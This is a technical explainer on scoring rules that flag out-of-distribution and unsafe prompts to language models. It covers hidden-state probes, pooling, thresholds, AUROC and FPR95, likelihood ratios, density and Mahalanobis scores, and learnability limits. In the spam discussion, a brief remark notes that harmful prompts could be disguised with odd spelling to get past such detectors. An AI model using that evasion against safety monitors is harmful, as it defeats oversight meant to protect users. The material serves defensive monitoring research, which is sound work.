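# Fixed and learned scoring rules for detecting out-of-distribution and unsafe inputs to language models

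## What a detection score is, and what makes it fixed, learned or adaptive

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than the data used to build a machine-learning system. Inputs from the same source as that data are in-distribution (ID). Unsafe-input detection is the related task of recognising inputs that the system should flag under some policy, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. For language models, the two tasks use mostly the same methods. A detector assigns each input a single number, the detection score, which is higher for more suspicious inputs, and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold.

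Developers want such detectors because training a model to refuse harmful requests has not proved robust enough. Adding a second language model to read every conversation is the obvious backstop, but it can double the cost of the service. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method that reads the numbers the first model already computes while processing a prompt. The findings informed detectors that Google has since deployed in Gemini, its main language model.

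### Following one prompt through a detector

A small example illustrates the steps. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes a software library for running detectors inside live systems. Khatri attached a detector to GPT-2, a small, old language model, and sent the model two prompts. One thanked somebody for sharing a recipe, and the other told the reader to shut up and called them a worthless idiot.

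GPT-2 cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens then pass through twelve layers, each of which produces a list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state (many papers say "activation"). This list has 768 entries in GPT-2 and 4,096 in LLaMA-3.1-8B, the larger open model used by the detector in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026). A prompt of n tokens therefore yields n vectors x₁, …, xₙ at each layer. Researchers must choose which layer to use. Kramár and colleagues take one from the middle of the model, and Khatri used layer 6, though layers 3 to 11 did about equally well in the same tests.

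Prompts differ in length, so the detector next has to reduce n vectors to one. This step is pooling. Khatri's detector keeps the hidden state of the last token and drops the rest, which is less wasteful than it sounds, because a token's hidden state already draws on the tokens before it. Other detectors average over all tokens (mean pooling), take the highest token score (max pooling), or learn weights for the average. The choice can matter a great deal for long inputs. If one token in a hundred scores 10 and the others score 0, the maximum is 10 and the mean is 0.1. With mean pooling and a linear rule, by contrast, it makes no difference whether the detector averages first and scores afterwards or the other way round, since

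w·(x₁ + … + xₙ)/n = (w·x₁ + … + w·xₙ)/n.

With a nonlinear rule the order generally does matter.

Now the vector needs to become a score. Khatri used a probe, which is a small classifier that reads hidden states, and in this case a logistic regression:

s = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here w holds one weight for each entry of the hidden state, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Khatri trained w and b on 1,400 online comments, half of which crowd workers had judged toxic. The recipe comment scored 0.025 and the insult 0.991. The threshold was 0.5, so GPT-2 continued the recipe comment, while the library stopped generation on the insult after one token, a line break. These prompts were easy, but on 300 comments held back from training, the probe ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one about 84% of the time.

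A score can trigger actions other than stopping the request. Kramár and colleagues also tried a probe with two thresholds. The system lets prompts with low scores through, flags those with high scores, and sends the rest to a full language model, which reads fewer than one prompt in ten. A detector can also score every token as it arrives. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built such a detector for a model from the company Reflection AI. In one example they plot, the score starts near zero, rises as a harmful request unfolds, and triggers the alert at the first token above the threshold.

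Practitioners commonly set a threshold by scoring a batch of normal inputs held out from training and choosing a value that only a tolerable share of them, often 5%, exceed. A value of 0.5 has no special status. The threshold is valid only for the score used to set it. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, point out that the raw output of logistic regression centres on zero while that of other simple rules does not, so a threshold cannot carry over from one to another.

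### Trained or not, adaptive or not

Detectors differ in two ways that are easy to confuse. The scoring rule may be trained or follow from a set formula. It may also apply the same weights to every input or let the input affect which tokens, features or reference examples count.

Take the difference of means. Average the hidden states of some unsafe examples to get μ₊, average those of some safe examples to get μ₋, and score a new input by

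s = (μ₊ − μ₋)·x.

That takes two averages and a subtraction, with no training. Logistic regression produces a score of the same form, w·x + b, but finds w by lowering a loss, a number that grows when the probe is confidently wrong. Bajwa and Poesio compare the two methods and note that they differ only in how they compute the direction, w. Once w and b are set, both methods use the same values for every prompt.

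An attention probe works differently. Write the score of a prompt as a weighted sum over its tokens:

s = a₁(v·x₁) + … + aₙ(v·xₙ).

Under mean pooling every aⱼ equals 1/n, whatever the tokens are. In its simplest form, an attention probe instead computes

aⱼ = exp(q·xⱼ) / (exp(q·x₁) + … + exp(q·xₙ)),

where training sets both q and v. A token's weight now depends on its own hidden state and on those of all the other tokens in the prompt.

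Adaptive weights do not require training. Nearest-neighbour distance stores the hidden states of many normal examples and scores an input by its distance from the closest one, or from the k-th closest. The stored example used for comparison depends on the input, but the method fits no parameters.

| | Same weights for every input | Weights depend on the input |
|---|---|---|
| **Set formula** | Difference of means | Nearest-neighbour distance |
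| **Trained rule** | Logistic regression on a mean-pooled vector | Attention probe |

A score can be nonlinear without being adaptive in this sense. For example, the Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input x lies from a class mean, in units of the class's spread in each direction. It squares and mixes the entries of x, but its weights are constant because it uses the same mean and spread for every input.

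Some detectors are hard to classify as fixed, learned or adaptive. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) sort safe examples into clusters and score an input by its distance from the nearest cluster centre, so the reference point changes with the input. The distance is a plain formula, but the clustering minimises a squared error, and the features come from a trained network that re-expresses each hidden state as a small number of active features. The detector is untrained only in the sense that it was not fitted to distinguish safe inputs from unsafe ones.

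Whether a rule is trained does not determine whether it uses unsafe examples. The difference of means is untrained, but it needs unsafe examples to compute μ₊. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) trains an attention-based score on normal text alone. It can also use auxiliary outliers, which are examples that stand in for the unknown inputs to be caught, if they are available.

### Measuring a detector

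Researchers compare detectors by running them on inputs whose true status they know. The false-positive rate is the share of normal inputs that a detector wrongly flags. Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of out-of-distribution or unsafe inputs that it correctly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a recall figure means little without the corresponding false-positive rate.

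Alfano and colleagues, for instance, report that their probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks at a threshold that flags at most 5% of benign validation traces. A trace is a whole recorded conversation and a chunk is one request, action or explanation inside it, so the two percentages count different units. Even a 5% false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct detections when unsafe prompts are rare. If 1,000 of a million prompts are unsafe, a detector with 93% recall and a 5% false-positive rate per prompt catches 930 unsafe prompts and wrongly flags 49,950 normal ones.

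AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, can be computed without choosing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen input that should be caught scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Khatri's 84% was an AUROC of 0.838. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it can be used to compare detectors that score on different scales.

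AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use. When Chen and colleagues ran their cluster-based detector on two models, the AUROC was higher on LLaMA3-8B (0.937) than on Ministral-8B (0.914), but recall at a 5% false-positive rate was lower on LLaMA3-8B (46%) than on Ministral-8B (68%). An operator who has to use one threshold would care more about the recall figures.

A deployed detector also has to use one threshold for every kind of outlier. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, object that test suites often reset the threshold for each new set of outliers. They set the threshold of ODIN, an image detector, to flag 5% of normal pictures. It then missed 4% of the outliers from one collection, 11% from another, and 51% from a collection of house numbers, even though the AUROC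 on the house numbers was 0.90.

### Two meanings of "FPR95"

Many OOD papers report FPR95, the false-positive rate at the threshold where the true-positive rate reaches 95%. Its meaning depends on which class the paper counts as positive, and papers differ on this.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, count the outliers as positive. Their FPR95 is the share of normal inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of outliers. The paper that introduced ODIN, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), counts the normal inputs as positive. Under that convention the 95% refers to normal inputs accepted, and the "false positives" are outliers that slipped through. FPR95 is then the share of outliers missed when the detector flags 5% of normal inputs, which gives a simple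 conversion:

recall at a 5% false-positive rate = 1 − FPR95 (with ID as positive).

The two versions of FPR95 can give very different values for the same detector. Suppose 90% of outliers score above every normal input, and the other 10% have the same score distribution as normal inputs. A threshold that flags 5% of normal inputs catches the first group and 5% of the second, so it misses 9.5% of outliers. Catching 95% of outliers requires a threshold low enough to flag half of the second group, which also flags half of all normal inputs. FPR95 is therefore 9.5% if normal inputs are the positive class and 50% if outliers are. AUROC is 0.95 in both cases, because swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the score leaves the ranking intact.

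Becktor, Schöller and colleagues found in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) that papers cite one another while switching between the two versions of FPR95 without comment. Work on text usually treats ID as positive, according to *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (2023). Another survey, *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), defines FPR95 as the share of outliers accepted as normal, but then describes it as a measure of false alarms, which is the other version. Both versions still appeared in 2026, when *OOD-RL-Bench* counted clean inputs above the threshold and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* counted outliers that passed as normal.

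Hofmann and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of normal text, and their scores have the opposite sign, so a high score means the text is normal. Their average FPR95 of 4.67% on a news-summarising task is therefore equivalent to an average recall of 95.33% at a 5% false-positive rate.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as unsafe

Hofmann and colleagues define an input x as out-of-distribution when p(x) < ε, where p is the probability density of the normal data and ε is a small cut-off. *Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xu and Ding, 2024) distinguishes subtle deviations within a familiar category, such as a defect in a manufactured part, from inputs that belong to no known category. None of these definitions depends on whether the input is harmful.

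A cooking recipe sent to a model that summarises news is out-of-distribution but harmless. In computer security, inputs that are unsafe but in-distribution are common. Kramár and colleagues chose that field for their study partly because harmful prompts there look very much like requests from people defending their own systems, and somewhat like everyday coding questions. For example, an administrator doing routine work and an intruder starting an attack may ask to scan a network in nearly the same words.

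*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) argues that a detector should learn what acceptable prompts look like and flag any that differ greatly from them. Such a detector needs no harmful examples, so it does not depend on a fixed list of threats that could become outdated. Across 18 benchmarks, the paper's method produced up to 40 times fewer false alarms than specialised safety models.

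How well this works depends on what the normal traffic contains. Chen and colleagues take the same approach, and in their main test the cluster-based detector reached an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.94 on six models. When they added harmless text from two sources the detector had never seen, the AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75. On three of the six models it was below 0.5, which means harmless inputs scored higher than unsafe ones more often than not. A correction fitted on 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data raised the AUROC above 0.96. The correction needs little data, but it does need examples of both unsafe inputs and the new harmless ones, and the method was meant to work without them.

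For a general-purpose chatbot, it is not obvious what the distribution of normal inputs is. Hofmann and colleagues list this among the obstacles to using their method on large language models, whose training data is vast, often secret, and gathered over several stages. In practice, "normal" means whatever reference set the operator has collected, and a score built on that set alone can measure only how improbable an input is under it. In principle, the best score is the likelihood ratio, which is the input's probability under the distribution to be detected divided by its probability under the normal one. Computing it therefore requires some model of both distributions.

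## The best possible score: the likelihood ratio

Suppose every prompt sent to a chatbot is one of three types, and the operator knows how common each type is among normal prompts and among unsafe ones.

| Prompt type | Share of normal prompts | Share of unsafe prompts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.89 | 11.1 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

One natural score is rarity in normal traffic, with less common types counted as more suspicious. From most to least suspicious, rarity ranks the types C, B, A, whereas the likelihood ratio ranks them B, C, A.

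Suppose the operator tolerates false alarms on 2% of normal prompts. Under the rarity score, flagging type C reaches that limit and catches 1% of unsafe prompts. The likelihood ratio ranks type B first, but flagging all type B prompts would flag 8% of normal prompts. The detector can instead flag a random quarter of them, which gives a false-positive rate of 0.25 × 0.08 = 2% and catches 0.25 × 0.89, or about 22%, of unsafe prompts.

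The two scores have similar AUROCs, 0.91 for the ratio and 0.89 for rarity, because they disagree only about the order of B and C. At a false-positive rate of 10%, both flag all of B and C and catch 90% of unsafe prompts. The other 10% are type A, and even the ratio, the best score available here, cannot catch them all without also flagging most normal traffic.

### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

The likelihood ratio of an input x is r(x) = p₁(x)/p₀(x), where p₀(x) is the probability (or density) of x under the distribution of normal inputs and p₁(x) is its probability (or density) under the distribution of inputs to be caught. A likelihood-ratio rule flags x if r(x) > t, passes it if r(x) < t, and at r(x) = t flags it with whatever probability brings the false-positive rate exactly to its target. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no rule with the same or a lower false-positive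 rate has higher recall.

The proof is short. Let φ*(x) be the probability that the ratio rule flags x, let φ(x) be the same probability for any rival rule, and look at the product

(φ*(x) − φ(x)) · (p₁(x) − t·p₀(x)).

It is never negative. Where p₁ exceeds t·p₀, the ratio rule always flags, so φ* = 1 and neither factor is negative. Where p₁ is below t·p₀, φ* = 0 and neither factor is positive. Summing the product over all inputs gives

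recall(φ*) − recall(φ) ≥ t · (FPR(φ*) − FPR(φ)),

where FPR is the false-positive rate. If the rival's false-positive rate is no higher than the ratio rule's, the right-hand side is at least zero, and so the ratio rule's recall is at least as high as the rival's.

The true likelihood ratio has the highest possible true-positive rate at every false-positive rate, so its ROC curve lies on or above that of any other score, and the area under it (AUROC) is the largest possible. Its AUROC is therefore at least 0.5, the value for random flagging.

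AUROC depends only on how a score ranks inputs, so log r(x) has the same AUROC as r(x). *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that two scores have the same AUROC on every pair of distributions if and only if one is a strictly increasing function of the other.

The lemma concerns only telling two sources apart. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that the ratio does not depend on the model's task, so it need not pick out the inputs that the model gets wrong. They ranked fourteen uncertainty methods twice, once by how well they detected outliers and once by how well they identified avoidable errors. On a set of images with about fifty human labels each, the two rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.18 for outliers close to the normal images and 0.04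 for distant ones.

### From the ratio to a decision

An operator usually wants to know how likely it is that a given prompt is unsafe. That depends on how common unsafe prompts are. If π is their share of all traffic, Bayes' rule gives

P(unsafe | x) = π·p₁(x) / (π·p₁(x) + (1 − π)·p₀(x)) = 1 / (1 + (1 − π)/(π·r(x))).

This probability, called the posterior, rises with r(x), so it ranks prompts in the same order as the ratio. The posterior odds that a prompt is unsafe are r(x) times the odds before the prompt was examined.

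Costs enter in the same way. Let a false alarm cost a and a miss cost m. Flagging is worthwhile when the expected cost of letting the prompt through exceeds the expected cost of stopping it, that is, when m·P(unsafe | x) > a·P(normal | x). Rearranged, the rule is to flag when

r(x) > ((1 − π)/π) · (a/m).

If one prompt in a thousand is unsafe, the prior odds that a prompt is normal are 999 to 1. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 999, and none of the three prompt types reaches it. If a miss is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 9.99 and the detector should flag type B, even though only about 1.1% of type B prompts are unsafe.

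So an operator who learns that attacks have become more frequent or more damaging should change only the threshold. The operator needs a new score only if p₀ or p₁ changes.

### What a density score assumes

Ranking inputs by rarity is the same as ranking them by the likelihood ratio when outliers are uniformly distributed. If p₁(x) is a constant c, then r(x) = c/p₀(x), so the inputs that are least probable under the distribution of normal inputs have the highest ratio. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use this to show that a density score has the best possible AUROC when outliers are uniform. Many detectors that aren't described in terms of density also assume uniform outliers. According to Lin and Gu (2023), in *FLatS*, Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance both amount to estimates of p₀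 alone.

However, what counts as "uniform" depends on how one describes the inputs. Suppose the operator divides type A into a hundred equally common subtypes. Each subtype accounts for 0.9% of normal prompts and is now rarer than type C, so the rarity score flags the most ordinary traffic first. The likelihood ratio is still 0.001/0.009, or 0.11, because each subtype also has a hundredth of type A's share of unsafe prompts.

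The same thing happens with hidden states, even though they are continuous. Suppose a feature's density on normal inputs is e^(−x) for positive x. The density is 0.90 at x = 0.1 and 0.37 at x = 1, so x = 1 looks more suspicious. If the detector records log x instead, the change of variable multiplies each density by x. The densities become 0.09 and 0.37, so x = 0.1 now looks more suspicious. The likelihood ratio stays the same because the extra factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

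A density score can therefore work in one representation and fail in another. Järve and colleagues suspected that density scores did poorly on images because the densities were fitted to raw pixels, so they fitted a density to the hidden states of an image classifier instead. The AUROC was 0.87 with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, as the normal data and the related collection CIFAR-100 as outliers, and 0.73 with the roles swapped.

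A density score can also fail when the density is fitted well. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) takes normal data from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and outliers from a much narrower bell curve with the same mean. The outliers sit where the normal density is highest, so on average they look more normal than the normal data. Lin and Gu work through a similar case with an outlier variance of 0.01. The normal density is higher at 0 than at 1, but the likelihood ratio is 10 at 0 and 10·e^(−49.5), practically zero, at 1.

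Zhang and Wischik use the example to explain why models fitted to CIFAR-10 assigned higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 photographs, a result that many researchers had called a paradox. In high dimensions, a region can have high density even if it contains no training examples, which is counterintuitive. For example, the density of a high-dimensional bell curve peaks at the centre, but nearly all samples fall in a thin shell far from it. Zhang and Wischik accept density as a test for outliers in the older statistical sense of improbable points, but they object to using it to decide which of two distributions an input came from.

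### A trained discriminator recovers the same ratio

Nobody has to estimate p₀ and p₁ separately. An alternative is to train a classifier to tell examples of one from examples of the other. Let a share ρ of the training examples come from p₁, let q be the classifier's output at x, and use the usual logarithmic loss. The expected loss at x is then

−ρ·p₁(x)·log q − (1 − ρ)·p₀(x)·log(1 − q).

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

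q/(1 − q) = (ρ/(1 − ρ)) · r(x).

The odds that an ideal classifier assigns equal the likelihood ratio times a constant that depends on the training mix. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that the two scores are equivalent because this constant does not change how inputs are ranked.

The constant matters when someone reads the output as a probability. The GPT-2 probe from the previous section, trained on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, gave an insult a score of 0.991, or odds of 110 to 1. If the probe were ideal and only one comment in a thousand were toxic, the correct odds would be 110/999, a probability of about 10%.

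All this assumes unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible classifier. The log-odds of a logistic regression are w·x + b, so it can match the ratio exactly only where log r(x) is linear in the hidden state x, as it is for some pairs of Gaussian distributions.

Bitterwolf and colleagues show that ranking inputs by density is equivalent to ranking them with a discriminator trained to separate normal data from uniform noise. Such a discriminator can tell photographs from static without learning much about the differences between kinds of photographs.

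Some methods that train on outliers turn out not to estimate the ratio. Outlier Exposure, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, trains a K-way classifier to spread its probability evenly over the classes when it sees an outlier, and treats low confidence as suspicious. Bitterwolf and colleagues derive what the ideal version of this score measures:

confidence = P(normal | x) · (m(x) − 1/K) + 1/K,

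where m(x) is the probability of the likeliest class, given that x is normal. A normal input that fits all K classes equally well has m(x) = 1/K, and so receives the same score as a certain outlier. That is a flaw if the training outliers match those met later. If they do not, the class information makes the score less dependent on the choice of training outliers. In image experiments that trained all the methods in the same way, they performed about equally well.

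### Stand-ins for the unknown outliers

In practice, p₁ is hard to estimate because operators have plenty of normal text but seldom know what they will need to catch. Zhang and Wischik propose interpreting many existing detectors as likelihood ratios that use a stand-in for p₁. The simplest stand-in is the uniform distribution. Another, from work on images, assigns higher probability to inputs that a general-purpose compressor can reduce to smaller files.

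For text, a broad corpus is an obvious candidate. FLatS, the method of Lin and Gu, scores an input by

s(x) = d(x, normal examples) − α · d(x, Wikipedia),

where d is the distance to the tenth-nearest neighbour among the hidden states of RoBERTa, a small language model. An input is suspicious if it lies far from the normal examples and close to general text. To justify this, Lin and Gu write each density as e^(−E(x)) divided by a constant, which makes log r(x) a difference of two E terms, and then put a distance in place of each E. That substitution is a heuristic. The factor α brings the two distances to a common scale, and they chose 0.5 from five candidate values.

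They tested FLatS on four collections of requests to digital assistants, treating some kinds of request as normal and the rest as outliers. FPR95, for which lower is better under either definition, averaged 14.9% for FLatS, 17.2% for Mahalanobis distance and 17.4% for nearest-neighbour distance without the Wikipedia term. The gain varied, with FPR95 falling from 13.4% to 9.6% on one collection of mixed commands but only from 42.0% to 40.0% on banking requests. Wikipedia probably helps little in distinguishing one banking query from another.

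A language model is itself a probability distribution over text, and this allows a more direct estimate. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, take a general model, fine-tune a copy of it on normal text, and divide the probability that the original assigns to an input by the probability that the copy assigns. The fine-tuned copy estimates p₀, and the original stands in for p₁ as a model of language in general. Both probabilities are products over tokens, so

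log r(x) = Σⱼ [log p_original(xⱼ | earlier tokens) − log p_tuned(xⱼ | earlier tokens)].

The method needs no training beyond the fine-tuning that many operators have already done, though it does mean running two models on every input. These are the AUROCs that Zhang and colleagues report for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2:

| Normal text | Text to catch | Likelihood alone | Original ÷ fine-tuned |
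|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Film-review sentences | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Voice commands | Two held-out kinds of command | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| Assistant requests (CLINC150) | Out-of-scope requests | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Email (Enron) | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Email (SpamAssassin) | Spam | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Text messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The 0.008 in the top row means the ranking was almost completely reversed. Newsgroup posts are much longer than film-review sentences, and each additional token lowers a text's probability, so the short outliers received much higher probabilities than the normal posts. Dividing by a second model's probability removes most of this effect.

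The bottom row shows the opposite result, and the ratio fell to 0.81 with a larger model of 13 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to spammers who deliberately misspell words to get past filters. A model of ordinary language assigns low probability to such text, so it approximates p₁ poorly. People could presumably exploit the same weakness by disguising harmful prompts with odd spelling.

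When labelled spam was available, Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model in the numerator on it. AUROC rose from 0.866 to 1.000 on text messages and was at least 0.998 on the two email collections, about as good as a RoBERTa classifier trained on the same labels. Labelled outliers are the best stand-in for later outliers, as long as the two are similar.

The ratio did worse on short questions. For a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on mathematics, the ratio computed on the question alone had an AUROC of only 0.13 at separating mathematics problems from general yes-or-no questions. The true ratio's AUROC cannot fall below 0.5, so at least one of the two models must have estimated its distribution poorly. Zhang and colleagues then had the fine-tuned model answer each question and scored the answer. Of the four variants they tried, only the ratio on the answer alone had an AUROC above 0.5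 in every test, including 0.61 on the test above.

These figures are dated, since RoBERTa and Llama 2 are both several generations old. The results also depended on the model. An earlier comparison using GPT-2 found that the same ratio performed worse than a detector trained by contrasting examples, and Zhang and colleagues credit their better results to larger models. A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), still describes the original-to-fine-tuned ratio as a way to detect outliers with language models.

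### No score is best against every threat

The lemma applies to two fully specified distributions. "Anything unlike the normal data" covers a whole family of distributions, and in general no single score is best for all of them. Nachman and Shih (2020) stress this limit in *Anomaly Detection with Density Estimation*, on the search for unknown particles, where physicists cannot say in advance what a new signal will look like.

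The three prompt types show why. Suppose a second group of attackers sends types A, B and C in proportions 0.10, 0.01 and 0.89. The best detector against this group flags C first and catches 89% of its prompts at a 2% false-positive rate. At the same false-positive rate, the detector built for the original attackers flags a quarter of type B and catches 0.25% of the second group's prompts. No single ranking is best against both groups, because it would have to put both B and C first.

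An operator who expects unsafe prompts from the two groups equally often can average the groups' distributions and use the likelihood ratio for the mixture. This score also flags C first. It catches 45% of unsafe prompts overall, the best possible average, but only 1% of those from the original group. Any choice of stand-in for p₁ involves a similar guess about which threats will occur.

Nachman and Shih's own method avoids naming the signal by comparing unlabelled data with a clean background. In the terms used here, if live traffic is a mixture of normal and unsafe prompts, then

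p_live(x)/p₀(x) = (1 − π) + π·r(x),

which increases with r(x). The ratio of live traffic to clean reference data thus ranks prompts as the true ratio does, for whatever mix of threats is present, without a single labelled example. On simulated collider data, the method raised the statistical significance of a signal by up to a factor of seven.

The live-to-clean ratio is hard to measure precisely enough. If one prompt in a thousand is unsafe, the ratio for type B is 1.01, so the operator would have to detect a 1% difference in frequency. A harmless change in what users ask about could easily cause a larger difference.

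### What a detector can learn from normal data alone

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, whether an algorithm given enough normal examples can approach the best detector for whatever outliers it later meets. They fix a set of possible pairs of normal and outlier distributions and a class of detection rules. They call the problem learnable if some algorithm, seeing only normal examples, gets as close as desired to the best rule in the class as the number of examples grows, at a rate that holds for every pair in the set.

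They prove that this is impossible if the set contains all pairs, unless all the rules in the class make the same decisions. Overlap between the two distributions is enough to cause failure. Each kind of error can be reduced to zero separately, since flagging nothing avoids all false alarms and flagging everything catches all outliers. Learnability requires one rule to achieve both minima at once, which no rule can do if some inputs can come from either distribution. The right compromise then depends on the outliers, and normal examples provide no information about them.

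Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that the same limit applies to AUROC. Detection is learnable only if the best AUROC against a mixture of two outlier distributions equals the average of the best AUROCs against each. The two groups of attackers above fail this condition, because their best AUROCs of 0.909 and 0.936 average 0.922, while the best AUROC against an equal mixture is 0.914. An algorithm trained only on normal prompts ranks prompts the same way whichever group appears, so it must fall short of the best AUROC against at least one group.

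Fang and colleagues show that learning can fail even when the two distributions share no inputs. In this setting, learning with standard neural networks of fixed size succeeds only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A finite sample leaves most of an infinite space unseen, and an unseen input might be an outlier or a normal input that the sample missed. They conclude that researchers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Performance does vary widely between tasks. The detector that Hofmann and colleagues trained on normal text alone did well in summarisation, but in English-to-French translation it missed about 70% of outliers at the same 5% false-positive rate.

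Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach more hopeful results with a looser definition of learnability, which lets the number of examples needed depend on the distributions instead of requiring one number that suffices for all. Separation alone still doesn't make detection learnable, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But detection becomes learnable if every outlier lies more than some known distance τ from every possible normal input.

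Their algorithm accepts an input only if it could not be an outlier under any pair of distributions consistent with the examples seen so far. When the gap τ is known, this is equivalent to thresholding the nearest-neighbour distance at τ. The rule never accepts an outlier, and its false-alarm rate approaches zero as stored examples fill the normal region. If that region also has a known maximum width, a single sample size suffices for all cases.

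Such a gap is plausible between news articles and cooking recipes. But if an administrator and an intruder type the same request to scan a network, the distance between their inputs is zero, so no gap can exist.

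## Fitting a score from class averages

Hidden states have thousands of dimensions, and no collection of prompts comes close to filling that space, so estimating their density requires strong assumptions. The usual assumption is that the hidden states for each class of input follow a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve. A mean and a covariance fully describe this distribution. Putting the means and covariances of the classes into the likelihood ratio gives most of the standard fixed scores, each under its own assumption about the normal inputs and the outliers.

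### The fitting steps

An operator first chooses a layer. No formula exists for this choice, so in practice the operator fits the score at several layers and compares the results on held-out examples. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) fitted a separate direction at every layer. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), on a safety filter for software built on language models, used the second-to-last layer. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) joined the features of an early and a late layer of an image classifier, and the average AUROC rose from 0.927 to 0.937. The standard deviation between training runs was 0.0085, so the gain may be partly due to chance.

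The next step is pooling. AdaptiveGuard averages over tokens, *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* keeps the last token, and the main analysis in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) uses max pooling. The operator must use the same pooling method for fitting and scoring.

The class mean μ_c is the average of the pooled vectors in class c. For the shared covariance, subtract from each example the mean of its own class, then average the products over all N examples:

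S = (1/N) · Σ_c Σ_(i in c) (xᵢ − μ_c)(xᵢ − μ_c)ᵀ.

The diagonal of S holds the variance of each coordinate of the hidden state around its class mean. The off-diagonal entries hold the covariance between each pair of coordinates.

Most of the scores need the inverse of S, which is where fits tend to go wrong. A hidden state with 4,096 entries gives S about 8.4 million distinct values, and with fewer than 4,096 examples S has no inverse at all. Even with somewhat more, some directions will show almost no variance by chance, and inversion turns those tiny variances into enormous weights. Regularisation prevents this. Ray adds 0.00001 to every diagonal entry. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* uses a method called Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which replaces S with

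(1 − α)·S + α·v·I,

where v is the average variance, I is the identity matrix, and a formula sets α between 0 and 1 from the data.

The last step is to compute the score:

| Score | Formula | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (μ₊ − μ₋)·x | Safe and unsafe |
| Linear discriminant | (μ₊ − μ₋)ᵀS⁻¹x | Safe and unsafe |
| Nearest-class Mahalanobis | smallest d_c(x) over the classes, where d_c(x) = (x − μ_c)ᵀS⁻¹(x − μ_c) | Normal, with labels if there are several classes |
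| Relative Mahalanobis | smallest d_c(x), minus the distance to a background mean using the background's own covariance | Normal, plus a background set |

Strictly speaking, the Mahalanobis distance is the square root of d_c(x). Most detection papers drop the root, which does not change how a single distance ranks inputs.

### Two classes with the same spread

Suppose safe hidden states are Gaussian with mean μ₋, unsafe ones are Gaussian with mean μ₊, and both have covariance S. The log-density of a Gaussian is −½(x − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(x − μ) plus a constant that depends only on S, so

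log r(x) = ½(x − μ₋)ᵀS⁻¹(x − μ₋) − ½(x − μ₊)ᵀS⁻¹(x − μ₊).

Multiplying out produces the term ½xᵀS⁻¹x twice with opposite signs. It cancels, leaving

log r(x) = (μ₊ − μ₋)ᵀS⁻¹x + constant.

This is the linear discriminant. For such data, the log-ratio is linear in x, so projecting every input onto the same direction gives the best possible ranking, and no adaptive score can do better. That direction also maximises the gap between the class means relative to the spread within the classes, whatever the shape of their distributions. Without the Gaussian assumption, though, the direction with the largest relative gap may not give the best ranking.

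The difference of means requires one more assumption, that the spread is the same in every direction. S is then a multiple of the identity matrix, and S⁻¹ only rescales the score. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* gives this condition, as does *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a study of directions that researchers add to hidden states to change a model's behaviour.

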